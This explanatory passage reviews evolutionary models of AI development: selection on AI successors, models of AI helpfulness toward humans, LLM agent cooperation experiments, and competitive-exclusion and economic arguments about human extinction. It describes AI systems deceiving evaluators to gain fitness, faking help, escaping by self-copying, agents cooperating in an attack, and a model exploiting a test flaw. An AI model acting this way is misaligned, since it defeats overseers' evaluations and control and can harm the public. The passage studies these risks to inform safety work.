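Here z is any measurable trait, and Δz̄ is the change in its average from one generation to the next. An individual's fitness is f, and f̄ is the average fitness. The first term on the right, a covariance, measures how closely the trait goes with fitness, and is positive if fitter individuals have more of the trait. In the second term, z′ is the average value of the trait among an individual's offspring, and E is an average over all parents, counting each parent once per offspring. The second term is zero if offspring are exactly like their parents.

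The trait can be fitness itself. If offspring also inherit their parents' fitness exactly, the equation becomes a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection:

Δf̄ = Var(f) / f̄

Var(f) is the variance of fitness, which measures how much individuals differ. It can't be negative, so average fitness can't fall.

In a population with 100 individuals of fitness 1 and 100 of fitness 2, where fitness is the number of offspring each one leaves, average fitness is 1.5. Every individual differs from this average by 0.5, so the variance is 0.25. Dividing the variance by the average gives an increase of about 0.17, so average fitness rises to about 1.67. Counting offspring gives the same answer, since the next generation has 100 individuals of fitness 1 and 200 of fitness 2. One generation later the average is 1.8. It keeps approaching 2 but cannot exceed it, because no fitter type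 appears.

The result changes if offspring differ from their parents. Suppose the fitter type's offspring have an average fitness of only 1.4, while the other type's offspring still have a fitness of 1. Selection still adds 0.17, but poor inheritance subtracts 0.4, so average fitness falls from 1.5 to about 1.27.

Mutation can have a similar effect in nature. Suppose one type of virus has a fitness of 2 but loses 60 per cent of its offspring to harmful mutations, while another has a fitness of 1.2 and loses 10 per cent. The first type multiplies by 0.8 in each generation and the second by 1.08, so the second wins. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and experiments have confirmed it in viruses.

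### When AI systems design their successors

Harris takes the contrast between small mutations and large design changes further, arguing that AI systems may design successors that have little in common with them after a single generation. In his model, each program proposes new programs, and people decide how much computing power each one gets, which determines its fitness. People therefore control the copying, as Boudry and Friederich assume, but not which new designs the programs propose.

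Under these conditions, fitness need not increase. In the simplest case, each program designs a single successor that is worse than itself. People can give the successors less computing power, but they have nothing better to choose. A program may be very good at its job but bad at designing other programs. A weak program might also lead to an excellent one several generations later.

Harris uses the term *lineage exponent* for the long-run growth rate of a program's whole line of descent:

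g = lim Z(s)^(1/s)

Z(s) is the size of the lineage after s generations, starting from 1, and the limit is the value the expression approaches as s grows. The lineage exponent is a geometric mean because growth multiplies across generations. Suppose a lineage's average fitness alternates between 1 and 4. The ordinary average is 2.5, but the lineage grows fourfold every two generations, so its exponent is 2. A lineage with a steady fitness of 2.2 would overtake it, growing about 2,656-fold in ten generations while the alternating lineage grows 1,024-fold.

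A lineage with a higher exponent than the rest of the population eventually takes over. But a breeder could not measure this exponent in advance, because it depends on programs that do not exist yet. People who always chose the best current system might therefore end up with a worse lineage.

Harris then adds a condition called *locking*, under which every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only copies of itself. He proves that if fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness will approach the highest level any program can reach.

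Locking works because a good design survives even if its successors fail. If locked copies with a fitness of 2 make up a tenth of a population, and everything else has a fitness of 1.5, the locked copies would become the majority in eight generations. Developers already do something similar when they keep a model's old weights and go back to them if a new version disappoints. If fitness has no upper limit, locking no longer guarantees that a good design survives. A very successful new program could displace all the locked copies while many of its own offspring were useless.

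### When deceiving evaluators pays

High fitness is good for people only if they give computing power to the systems that are really best for them. Harris considers what happens if they can be fooled. He divides a system's fitness into two parts:

f = f_C + f_D

f_C is the fitness the system gains from real capability, and f_D is the fitness it gains from deceiving its evaluators. He assumes that the two vary and pass to successors independently. He proves that, with locking and an upper limit on fitness, selection will drive both to their maximum.

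For example, suppose a fully capable and honest system has a fitness of 10, and deception adds 3. The deceptive system then multiplies 1.3 times as fast. If deceptive systems made up 1 per cent of the population at first, they would make up about two-thirds after 20 generations. Capability would not protect people, because the deceptive systems would be just as capable as the honest ones.

Harris's model weakens Boudry and Friederich's objection that deception presupposes selfishness, because in it deception can be any trait that makes evaluators think a system is better than it is, with or without a motive. In a realistic example from Hendrycks, people who train a model by rewarding answers they believe are true will sometimes reward false answers that match their own mistakes. The model can learn to tell people what they want to hear even if it has no motive of its own. Selection could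 then strengthen this tendency from one generation to the next.

Harris does not show that this will happen. He assumes that deception is an advantage, but developers could make it a disadvantage by catching enough deceptive systems. In the example, developers who deleted every deceptive system they detected would need to catch more than 23 per cent of them in each generation, because 77 per cent of 13 is about 10. The model leaves out communication and alliances between AI systems, and it does not allow programs to merge, although developers already merge models. It also does not show that selection would favour a desire for power.

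Harris's model does show that domestication offers less protection than Boudry and Friederich suggest, because selection can favour systems that deceive people even when those people control all the copying. Control over copying protects people only to the extent that their evaluations measure what they want. Dog breeders can judge docility fairly well, because they live with their dogs and a dog is unlikely to fake a good temper for years. Developers have to judge an AI system from a limited set of tests, and the system may be able to recognise that it is being tested.

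Even accurate evaluation might not prevent rare disasters. Harris proves that the average value of AI systems to people will settle at the level associated with maximum fitness, but only under certain assumptions, including that no single system can do unlimited harm. If one bad system could cause a catastrophe, a good average would not be enough. If a million systems were running and 99.999 per cent of them were close to the best possible, there would still be ten that were not.

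Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. This would remove the advantage of deceiving human evaluators, but systems could still exploit flaws in the tests, as the boat that went in circles did with its objective score. Objective tests would work best for abilities that are easy to measure, such as solving equations. It is much harder to write an automatic test for whether a system will stay honest when nobody is checking.

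## When would selection favour AI that benefits humans?

In Harris's model, people who copy AI systems based on flawed tests can end up copying the ones that deceive them. Lo and Zhao, in a preprint dated November 2026, study how people also affect which systems spread by deciding which ones to repair when they fail. If people mainly repair the systems that have helped them, helping could benefit even a system that cares about nobody. This would be a mutualism like the one Butler hoped for, but Lo and Zhao find that AI's need for people would not be enough to produce it.

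### Helping as insurance

In the model, an AI lineage consists of copies that share weights and infrastructure. Each generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year. In a normal generation, every copy earns resources, such as revenue, that can be used to make more copies. A copy can put all of these resources into growth or use a fraction *c* for a service to humans, such as public health work. Lo and Zhao call the second choice "aligned", but "helpful" is a plainer word because their definition concerns a system's behaviour, not its goals.

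In each generation, there is a probability *p* of a shared failure that hits every copy in the lineage at once, such as a fault in the common weights or a collapse in the energy supply. Copies then leave descendants only if they are restored. People restore a helpful copy with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how accurately they target their support. Each copy that people restore leaves *hH* copies. If the lineage can also restore itself, that adds *hA* for every copy.

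Suppose people restore copies without regard to how they behaved, so that *s* is 1/2. Helping could still make people healthier and richer, and they might then buy more computing power, but every lineage would gain from that. Say two lineages start at equal size and one uses 10 per cent of its resources to help people. If this makes both grow 20 per cent faster, the helpful lineage grows by a factor of 0.9 × 1.2, or 1.08, per generation, and the other by 1.2. The helpful lineage grows faster than it would if neither helped, but its share falls from a half to about 11 per cent after 20 generations. This would happen even if neither lineage could exist without humans.

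Targeted restoration is different because the benefit goes to the copies that helped. Let *p* be 0.02, so that a failure comes once in 50 generations on average, and let *c* be 0.1. If people target perfectly and lineages can't restore themselves, a lineage that never helps grows fastest until the first failure and then dies out. A lineage in which every copy helps survives the failure but loses 10 per cent of its growth in each normal generation. After 49 normal generations and one failure, it has 0.9⁴⁹, or 0.6 per cent, of the copies it would have had if helping didn't slow its growth. If only a fifth of the copies help, the lineage loses four-fifths of its members in the failure but only 2 per cent of its growth in each normal generation. It ends up with 0.98⁴⁹ × 0.2, or 7.4 per cent, which is 13 times as many copies as the lineage that always helped, so a lineage can help too much.

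When humans offer only restoration, selection favours the following share of helpful behaviour:

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(hA/hH)/r

Here *r* = 2*s* − 1, the difference between a helpful copy's chance of rescue and a self-directed copy's. The formula applies when *s* is above 1/2. If it gives a number below 0 or above 1, the share is 0 or 1, respectively. The first term is the value of the insurance, which rises as failures become more common and falls as help takes more to provide. The second term reduces the share to account for rescues of copies that did not help, and the third reduces it to account for the lineage's ability to rescue itself.

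In the example, perfect targeting with no self-restoration gives a share of 0.20. If the accuracy *s* is 0.9, the second term is 0.98 × 0.1 / 0.8, or about 0.12, which leaves a share of about 0.08. Help disappears when accuracy is below about 0.86. At an accuracy of 0.9, help also disappears once self-restoration exceeds about 6 per cent of human restoration. Above about 20 per cent, it disappears even with perfect targeting. A lineage could therefore rely on people for most of its recovery and still gain nothing by helping them.

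The advantage of helping can also be small. When *s* is 0.9, a lineage with the ideal share of 0.08 is only about 11 per cent larger after the same 49 normal generations and one failure than a lineage that never helps. Those 50 generations would last between 12 and 50 years.

### Paying for help

People can also reward helpful systems in normal times, with money, data or hardware. Lo and Zhao write *B* for the size of the reward, as a fraction of what a copy earns. Since people reward helpful copies with probability *s* and others with probability 1 − *s*, helping brings in an extra *rB* on average and costs *c*. Selection favours complete helpfulness if *s* is above 1/2 and

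rB ≥ c

With an accuracy of 0.9 and a cost of 0.1, the reward has to be at least 12.5 per cent of a copy's earnings. A smaller reward of 5 per cent would still raise the favoured share from about 0.08 to 0.21, because it makes the insurance cheaper.

The condition resembles Hamilton's rule, with targeting in place of relatedness. Relatedness comes with birth, but somebody has to find out which machines helped.

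In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up markets of 20 language-model agents that earned currency by answering arithmetic problems. All ran on the same model and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives. Rewritten copies of successful agents' prompts replaced agents that went bankrupt. One market fined agents for wrong answers. The other paid the same for any answer but charged agents for each token, roughly a word or part of a word, they produced.

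Over 25 rounds, average accuracy in the first market rose from 37 to 94 per cent. In the second it fell from 37 to 10 per cent, because prompts that led to short answers also led to less working out. The agents did not know the payment rules and received no feedback, so none of them could have decided to skimp on the work.

Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version without selection, removing agents at random. Accuracy rose to 67 per cent, although with ten runs the change could have been chance. Some of the improvement in the first market may therefore have come from the way the model rewrites prompts. Rewriting can't explain the collapse in the second market, since on its own it seems to have raised accuracy. In Lo and Zhao's terms, *r* was zero in the second market, because a wrong answer earned as much as a right one.

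Payment seems a more realistic basis for helpfulness than rescue, since most commercial systems already depend on payment and failures large enough to destroy a lineage may be very rare. But customers pay for what helps them, even when it harms others, so *r* can be high among customers but low for humanity as a whole.

### How the incentive could disappear

Lo and Zhao show that selection can undermine the conditions that make helping worthwhile. A lineage could put its resources into its own backups instead of into helping people. If a rescued copy leaves one copy and *s* is 0.9, each unit of resources put into helping yields 8 units of extra restoration after a failure. If a unit put into backups yielded more than 8, selection would favour backups alone. The change would be abrupt, because helping and backups do the same job and a lineage does best with whichever restores more per unit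 of resources. Gradual progress in backup technology could therefore have no effect on helpfulness for a long time and then end it.

Growth could have the same effect without any new technology. Engineers can rebuild only so many data centres at once, so if the number of copies rises, each gets less human support after a failure. If self-restoration is initially worth 1 per cent of human restoration and accuracy is 0.9, the AI population would need to grow only about sixfold for help to disappear. If AI can keep growing without human rescue, the loss eventually becomes permanent. However, this mechanism depends on what has failed. A software patch can repair every copy of a model at once, which is how Lo and Zhao assume restoration works elsewhere in the paper.

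People's support for helpful AI is fragile too. Working out which systems are helpful takes effort, and people who make no effort may still benefit. Lo and Zhao imagine two inherited types of person, those who target their support at helpful systems and those who restore systems at random. If both types benefit equally, those who restore at random leave more descendants because they avoid the effort, and targeting dies out. In the running example, help from AI disappears when 71 per cent of people or fewer target their support, even if those who do never make a mistake. Targeting can survive if the people who do it keep some of the benefit for themselves, but only when enough others already do it.

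Genetic change of this kind would be slow, as the breeder's equation shows, so it is unlikely to matter on the timescale of AI development. But free-riding can happen without genetic change. For example, a firm that skips an expensive evaluation saves money immediately and still benefits from other firms' evaluations. Societies often deal with such problems through taxes and regulation, and Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions could change their result.

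### When people judge badly

People can currently refuse to deploy a system at all, which is a stronger tool than rescue. Lo and Zhao treat this refusal as a penalty, the fraction of its offspring that a system loses when evaluators judge it to be self-directed. They compare four types of system: one that pursues its own growth, one that helps, one that fakes helping, and one that escapes by copying itself where people can't stop it. In their example, helping reduces growth by 10 per cent, faking help by 15 per cent and escaping by 20 per cent. Evaluators misjudge 10 per cent of the self-directed and helpful systems, but fakers always pass.

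| Penalty | Self-directed | Helpful | Faking help | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Each number is a type's growth rate relative to a system that faces no costs or penalties. When the penalty is weak, self-directed systems grow fastest. When it is very strong, fakers do, because evaluators wrongly penalise some of the systems that really help. Systems that really help grow fastest only when the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent.

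Better evaluation would widen this range. If evaluators misjudged 5 per cent of systems instead of 10, selection would favour genuine help even under the maximum penalty. But the example assumes that faking help takes more effort than giving it. If faking took less effort, no penalty could make selection favour genuine help. It seems quite possible that faking would take less, since it is often easier to report that a task is finished than to finish it. The same danger arises in Harris's model.

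An effective penalty changes what selection favours only while people apply it. If people stop penalising systems and restore them regardless of behaviour, and helping reduces fitness by 5 per cent, then over 50 normal AI generations a fully helpful type shrinks to about 8 per cent of its former size relative to a self-directed type. If people still target their support, the decline can be slow. In Lo and Zhao's simulations of that case, the helpful share averaged at least 0.87 over the first human generation after control ended, although selection favoured long-run shares of 0.20, 0.38 and 0.48. Someone who studied those systems 25 years after control ended could easily mistake the effects of past control for a stable mutualism.

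### Would there be enough help?

Selection could favour some help but not enough for people to survive. To study this, Lo and Zhao assume that helpful AI activity raises the growth rate of the human population, that self-directed activity lowers it, and that both effects strengthen as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If these effects can grow without limit, the share of helpful behaviour that humans need is

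f_req = β₋ / (β₊ + β₋)

where β₊ measures the benefit of helpful activity and β₋ the harm of self-directed activity. If the two are equally strong, at least half of AI behaviour has to be helpful. In the running example, selection by restoration alone never favours a share above 0.20, so helpful activity would have to do more than four times as much good as self-directed activity does harm. At an accuracy of 0.9, where the share is about 0.08, it would have to do about twelve times as much. AI lineages could therefore go on helping people while the human population declined to nothing.

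The human population in the model dwindles to zero only if AI can also outgrow humans without people restoring it after failures. If AI lineages cannot restore themselves, the human population never reaches zero. As people become fewer, they can restore fewer copies, so each failure cuts the AI population more deeply. The harm from AI then falls and people recover. In one of Lo and Zhao's simulations, this cycle protects humans even though selection favours AI that helps them too little.

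When AI can restore itself, that protection is lost and a decline in the human population can reinforce itself. Fewer people do less to restore AI, so AI gains less from helping them, becomes less helpful, and the population falls further. Growth can reinforce itself in the same way. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from one starting point, changing only when failures occurred. In 52 per cent of them, the helpful share reached the required level within ten human generations. In the two runs they show in detail, people did well when five failures came in the first human generation and died out when only one did. The failures slowed the growth of AI, which gave the human population time to become large enough for its support to matter.

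### What do these results depend on?

Nobody has measured the quantities in the model. The probability of a shared failure is especially uncertain, because there is no record of failures that would destroy every copy except those people restored. The formula also depends on the length of a generation, since *p* and *c* are both defined per training cycle.

Lo and Zhao tested how sensitive their results were by drawing 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they considered illustrative, assuming no rewards and no self-restoration. Selection favoured some help in 7.9 per cent of the draws, and enough help for human survival in 2.4 per cent. The share with enough help for survival rose to 36.4 per cent when they added a reward worth 20 per cent of a copy's earnings. It rose to 99.7 per cent when they instead simultaneously made failures more common, help cheaper, targeting more accurate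 and the required share lower. The percentages depend on the ranges chosen, and Lo and Zhao warn against reading them as the odds of any future.

The insurance argument also depends on the copies in a lineage acting independently, so that some help while others do not. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao consider the opposite extreme, in which all copies do the same thing in each generation. A lineage cannot then spread its risks, and selection favours either always helping or never helping. With *p* at 0.02 and *c* at 0.1, the accuracy needed for any help to survive rises from about 86 per cent to more than 99 per cent. The assumption of independence is probably the weakest point in the argument, because the shared weights that make copies fail together also make them likely to behave alike.

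Another doubtful assumption is that people will choose which systems to restore according to how much those systems have helped humanity. After a failure, a system's owner will usually repair it if it makes money. Restoration would favour the systems that benefit people in general only if those were also the profitable ones, or if governments had some say in what was restored.

The model assumes that helping puts an AI at a disadvantage unless people reward it, but much useful work already benefits the AI that does it. A translation system attracts users by translating well, so selection will favour good translation even without insurance. The model is most relevant to help that nobody pays for, such as protecting people who are not customers.

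### Do AI agents evolve cooperation with one another?

Experiments on cooperation have mostly studied populations made up only of AI agents. In an early example, Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had groups of 12 language-model agents play a donor game. In each round, half of the agents could give away some of their resources, and the recipient got twice what the donor gave up. No two agents met more than once, but donors could see how their partner had recently behaved, so generous agents could benefit from their reputation. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived into the next generation, joined by six new agents that read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

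Over ten generations, cooperation increased with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash and declined with GPT-4o. Even with Claude, it took hold in only three of five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away 50 to 54 per cent of its resources on average, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. This suggests that cooperation takes hold only if the first generation is generous enough, though five runs are too few to establish it. Vallinder and Hughes also noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they had learned from, so the way Claude rewrites strategies may explain part of the increase. They had no comparison group without selection, so they could not rule this out.

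Newer models also tend to produce cooperative populations in small groups. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating in any single round but both do badly if both cheat. The strategies then competed in simulated populations of 12, where those with higher payoffs left more copies until only one type remained. When the populations started with equal numbers of each type, cooperative strategies took over most often in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt, and neutral strategies narrowly won in the other two.

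Aggression did much better when it started with eight of the 12 places and random errors reversed a tenth of all moves, taking over in 52 to 77 per cent of runs, depending on the model and prompt. But a type that starts with two-thirds of the population would take over in about 67 per cent of runs by chance. For most combinations of model and prompt, errors seem to have removed the advantage of cooperation without giving aggression much of one. Errors could do this because players who reward cooperation and punish cheating will sometimes punish an error as if it were cheating.

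Group size makes a large difference. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users, each of whom relied on one of three models and told it to act either selfishly or for the collective good. Users tended to copy others who were doing better. In one game, players could contribute a unit to a common fund, which doubled it and shared the result equally. A contributor gets back half a unit in a group of four, but only 0.03 in a group of 64.

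Selfish instructions dominated groups of 64 after 2,000 generations in all three games that Willis and colleagues tested. These groups reached 4 to 23 per cent on a scale from the worst possible total payoff to the best, while groups of four reached 57 to 91 per cent. In small groups, chance sometimes puts cooperators mostly with one another, and their success makes cooperation spread. The players could see how many others had cooperated but not which ones, and they could not communicate. Real agents may have more ways to identify and exclude cheats.

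Suitable rules can reverse the effect of selection. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models consistently refused to cooperate in games played only once. The researchers then tried repeating the game, publishing each player's record, letting players delegate their decisions to a mediator, and letting them sign contracts. Mediators and contracts worked best. When the researchers simulated selection for the highest individual payoff under these rules, cooperation increased.

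A contract can give selfish players a reason to cooperate. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each and two cheats get 1 each. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the cooperator with nothing. Suppose both players agree that anyone who cheats a cooperator must pay the victim 2. Cheating a cooperator then yields 1 instead of 3, and the cheated cooperator ends up with 2 instead of 0. Each player now does better by cooperating whatever the other does, so selection for selfish gain favours cooperation, provided someone can enforce the contract.

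### Cooperation with whom?

None of these results shows that AI agents would evolve to cooperate with people. The agents in the experiments benefited from cooperating because other agents could reward or exclude them, and a contract between two agents does not necessarily protect anyone else. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof (2026), in *Serious Games*, apply similar games, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma, to humans and AI, but their discussion is conceptual and their simulation is only illustrative.

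Cooperation among AI systems can also harm people. Vallinder and Hughes warn that agents working for different companies might learn to fix prices. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, found in August 2026 that hundreds of agents had worked together in the July attack on Hugging Face. An agent that shares information and keeps its promises to other agents might score well in a donor game and still take part in such an attack.

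A direct test of Lo and Zhao's idea would include people, or at least simulated people, in the population. The agents' survival would depend on these people, who would know only imperfectly which agents had helped them. Researchers could vary how accurately people judged the agents and how well the agents could recover by themselves, then see whether help disappeared under the conditions the formula predicts.

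## Could competition with AI drive humans extinct?

In Lo and Zhao's model, the human population can dwindle to nothing if AI does people more harm than good. Ecologists have an older account of how one population can eliminate another, called competitive exclusion. Two species that live on the same limited resources are unlikely to coexist, because whichever can still grow when supplies are short will in time leave too little for the other, even if neither attacks. *Evolution equations with applications to population dynamics* (2021) gives the example of Britain, where the introduced grey squirrel lives in the same hardwood forests as the red squirrel and depends on the same resources.

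### How competitive exclusion works

The competitive exclusion principle is often named after Georgy Gause, who grew competing microbes together in the 1930s. One species did not always eliminate the other in his cultures, and *Leslie Population Models in Predator-prey and Competitive populations* (2024) uses his work as a classic example of coexistence. The principle may also apply to people. *Gause's exclusion principle revisited* mentions a conjecture that it explains why Europe's Neanderthals died out.

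The standard equations come from Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. For a population of humans, H, and a population of AI systems, A, they are:

dH/dt = r_H × H × (1 − (H + αA) / K_H)

dA/dt = r_A × A × (1 − (A + βH) / K_A)

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two populations grow. Each r is a population's growth rate per member when resources are plentiful. Each K is a carrying capacity, the largest population that the resources could support without the competitor. The effect of AI on humans is α, and the effect of humans on AI is β. If α is 1, an extra unit of AI uses up as much of what humans need as an extra human would.

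Suppose the carrying capacity is 100 for humans and 150 for AI. Each AI takes up one human place (α = 1), and each human takes up half an AI place (β = 0.5). A human population of 100 then takes up only 50 of AI's 150 places, so AI can grow. Once AI reaches 150, it takes up the equivalent of 150 human places, which is more than the 100 that exist. The human population then shrinks, whatever its size, until it reaches zero.

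Now lower α to 0.5. At its full size of 150, AI would take up only 75 of the 100 human places, so a small human population could recover. The two populations stop changing when

H + 0.5A = 100 and A + 0.5H = 150

which gives about 33 humans and 133 units of AI. People survive, at a third of their former number. AI is no less intelligent in this case than in the first, and no kinder. It just needs less of what people need.

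In general, humans persist if α × K_A is less than K_H, meaning that AI at its full size would take less than the whole human resource base. Here that requires an α below two-thirds. *Some "counterintuitive" results in two species competition* (2020) gives the full condition for exclusion. The growth rates cancel out of it, so an AI population that multiplied a thousand times faster would only reach the same end point sooner. Greater ability could still matter by raising AI's carrying capacity. If α stayed at 0.5 and that capacity rose above 200, humans would die out. But if the additional AI ran on something people don't use, such as sunlight far from Earth, the average α would fall as AI grew, and people could survive.

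The equations allow two other outcomes, which *Coevolution Based Adaptive Monte Carlo Localization (CEAMCL)* describes in an engineering application. Humans could exclude AI, or the winner could depend on who starts ahead, and humans are currently ahead. The head start would matter if α were 1 and β were 2, for example, because 100 humans would take up 200 AI places and leave AI no room to get started, while 150 units of AI would leave no room for humans.

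This kind of exclusion is slow. In the first example, eight billion people would take about 1,500 years to die out if the human population could grow by at most 3 per cent a year and AI were already close to full size. A faster extinction would need a cause the equations leave out, such as violence or a sudden collapse of the food supply.

The equations also leave out property, law, trade and people's ability to limit how much AI anyone builds, although people currently decide that. They keep α fixed, whereas competitors can adapt. *Individual-based model for coevolving competing populations* simulates species that evolve away from each other's way of life until both can persist. The equations also assume that each side only harms the other. If AI helped farmers grow more food, α could be negative, and *Evolution equations with applications to population dynamics* points out that the model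 would then no longer describe competition. The equations can show what extinction by competition would require, but nobody has measured α for people and AI.

### The gorilla comparison

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the best-known comparison between AI and a rival species in his book *Human Compatible*. He asks whether people could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are, and calls this the gorilla problem. As Campanella (2024) retells it, the ancestors of modern gorillas gave rise by chance to the human lineage around ten million years ago. Humans then developed much bigger brains and came to dominate the world.

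What happens to gorillas now depends on people. According to Information Matters, mountain gorillas almost died out in the 1980s, and conservation has brought their number back to around 1,000. People wanted land and other things that gorillas needed but never set out to eliminate them, which fits the model of exclusion. But the recovery shows that a more intelligent species can choose to keep a less intelligent one alive. The outcome for the weaker party depends on what the stronger one wants, and Russell does not claim otherwise. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) quotes him as saying that "a combination of misalignment and competence is where the problem comes from".

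In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, Russell said that chimpanzees cannot understand how humans could make them extinct, because they cannot comprehend nuclear weapons. People might be just as unable to picture what a superintelligence could do to them. The comparison is a fair reply to anyone who feels safe because they can't think of how AI could cause human extinction. But it doesn't help estimate how likely extinction is, because the same argument could be made about a danger that did not exist.

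People have an advantage over AI that gorillas' ancestors never had over humans, because developers choose how to build AI and whether to release it. Russell worries that this advantage may not last. In NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, he asked how people could retain power forever over entities more powerful than themselves. If people lost that power, they could still survive without influence.

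### Would AI need what people need?

AI's niche overlaps with that of humans even though computers do not eat, because data centres use land, electricity and metals that people could use for other things. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue in *AI Survival Stories* that most goals require scarce resources. An AI system could therefore come into conflict with people even if it had no feelings about them. A second cause of conflict, they add, is that people will try to control the system and it may resist.

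A common reply is that the solar system is so big that a superintelligence could leave Earth alone. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes this in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Earth intercepts less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, so a machine civilisation that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose very little by leaving a gap to let sunlight reach Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't send a stranger the money unless he wants to. Yudkowsky calculates that human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight reaching Earth. An AI that cared at all about people could therefore keep them alive with a tiny share of its energy, but one that didn't care would still be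 slightly better off without the gap.

The argument that competition with AI could drive humans extinct assumes that AI would want nearly all the energy it could get. Yudkowsky argues that an AI that wanted little would not be the last one built. If a company's system escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. Cappelen and his co-authors make the same argument about an AI that leaves Earth peacefully. They write that indifferent AI is "not an equilibrium" because the laboratories would keep working until they had a system they could exploit.

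This argument, in which developers do the selecting, is convincing as a reason to expect AI systems that don't sit idle, but less convincing as a reason to expect systems that seek unlimited resources. A company pays for its electricity, so it has a reason to prefer systems that do the same work with less of it, and a system can work tirelessly at its assigned task without pursuing anything beyond it. Yudkowsky's example of ambition is a 2024 test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a computer that had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test's software and used it to start the target and print the answer. It went outside the exercise its designers had imagined, but only to complete the task it was given. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, also during a test, is better evidence that such persistence can harm outsiders. Neither case involved an AI system gathering resources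 for their own sake.

### Would trade protect people?

Many economists would object that AI does not have to take what people have, because both sides could gain from trade. This argument rests on comparative advantage. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less to do it than someone else would. Everyone has a comparative advantage in something, even people who are worse than others at everything.

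The economist Noah Smith applies this to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 essay that he republished with clarifications in 2026. In his example, a certain amount of computing power can provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000, while a human doctor can provide an appointment worth $200. The AI is five times as good a doctor, but if its owner assigns it to engineering and the human sees the patient, they produce $2,200 in total, compared with $1,000 if the AI sees the patient and the human does nothing. The human therefore keeps the job. Smith thinks such jobs could pay well in an economy that AI had made very rich.

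The argument from comparative advantage works only if AI faces a limit that does not also apply to people. Computing power is such a limit because human brains do not run on chips, but people need energy and land too, so those do not qualify. Smith discusses horses, whose numbers collapsed after motor vehicles arrived. Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their owners could make more money by using the stables and the labour of caring for them in other ways. Smith has clarified that he thinks comparative advantage would protect human jobs if something kept AI from taking too much energy and land, and he favours laws to ensure this.

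Suppose a plot of land could either feed one person, whose work is worth $50 a day, or hold computers that earn $500 a day. The person would still have a comparative advantage in some task, but the landowner could charge up to $500 a day in rent, and the person could not afford the land that feeds them. Yudkowsky makes the more general point that the arithmetic of comparative advantage assumes each party's labour will continue to exist.

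Matthew Barnett, in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, shows how wages could fall that far. He uses a standard model in which output depends on labour, capital, technology and a fixed supply of land. If AI can do every job, building more of it is equivalent to adding workers. Suppose AI multiplies both labour and capital by *n*, while better technology multiplies productivity by *T*. Wages then change by a factor of

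T / nᶜ

where *c* is land's share of income. If land's share is 10 per cent and *n* is 1,000, wages halve unless technology doubles productivity. That is a mild effect, and technology could outpace it for a long time. Wages would fall much further if AI workers multiplied faster than factories and roads. If labour's share of income were 60 per cent, a thousandfold increase in labour alone would cut wages by 94 per cent.

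Barnett expects technology to support wages for many years, but not forever, because productivity can't grow indefinitely. Growth of just 1 per cent a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops improving, more AI means lower wages. In an economy of humans alone, wages that fell below subsistence would eventually recover, because people would starve and labour would become scarce. If AI can replace every worker, wages can keep falling to the cost of running a machine, which is an economic form of competitive exclusion. Barnett guesses, without deriving the figures from the model, that human wages have about a one in three chance of crashing below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100.

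Wages below subsistence would not be enough to cause extinction. Children and pensioners already live without wages, and people, unlike horses, can own land or shares in AI companies. Governments could also tax the owners of AI and pay everyone else. Barnett's argument therefore depends heavily on whether people keep their property and political power.

Gains from trade do not guarantee human survival. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that nobody has to pay for what they can take. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* argues that trade does not make people safer unless they are already protected against seizure. Suppose an AI system could earn $10,000 by trading with a landowner or gain $1 million by seizing the land. If a failed attempt cost nothing, seizure would be more profitable on average than trade whenever its chance of success was above 1 per cent.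 If failure cost $10 million, that threshold would rise to 91 per cent. In this example, enforcement deters seizure far more than the profits from trade do.

### Does evolution show that AI will want the wrong things?

Competition over resources explains how people and AI could come into conflict, but not why AI systems trained to help people would disregard them. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use evolution to explain why they would. They treat natural selection as a precedent for training, so their argument does not require AI systems to reproduce, compete or form a population.

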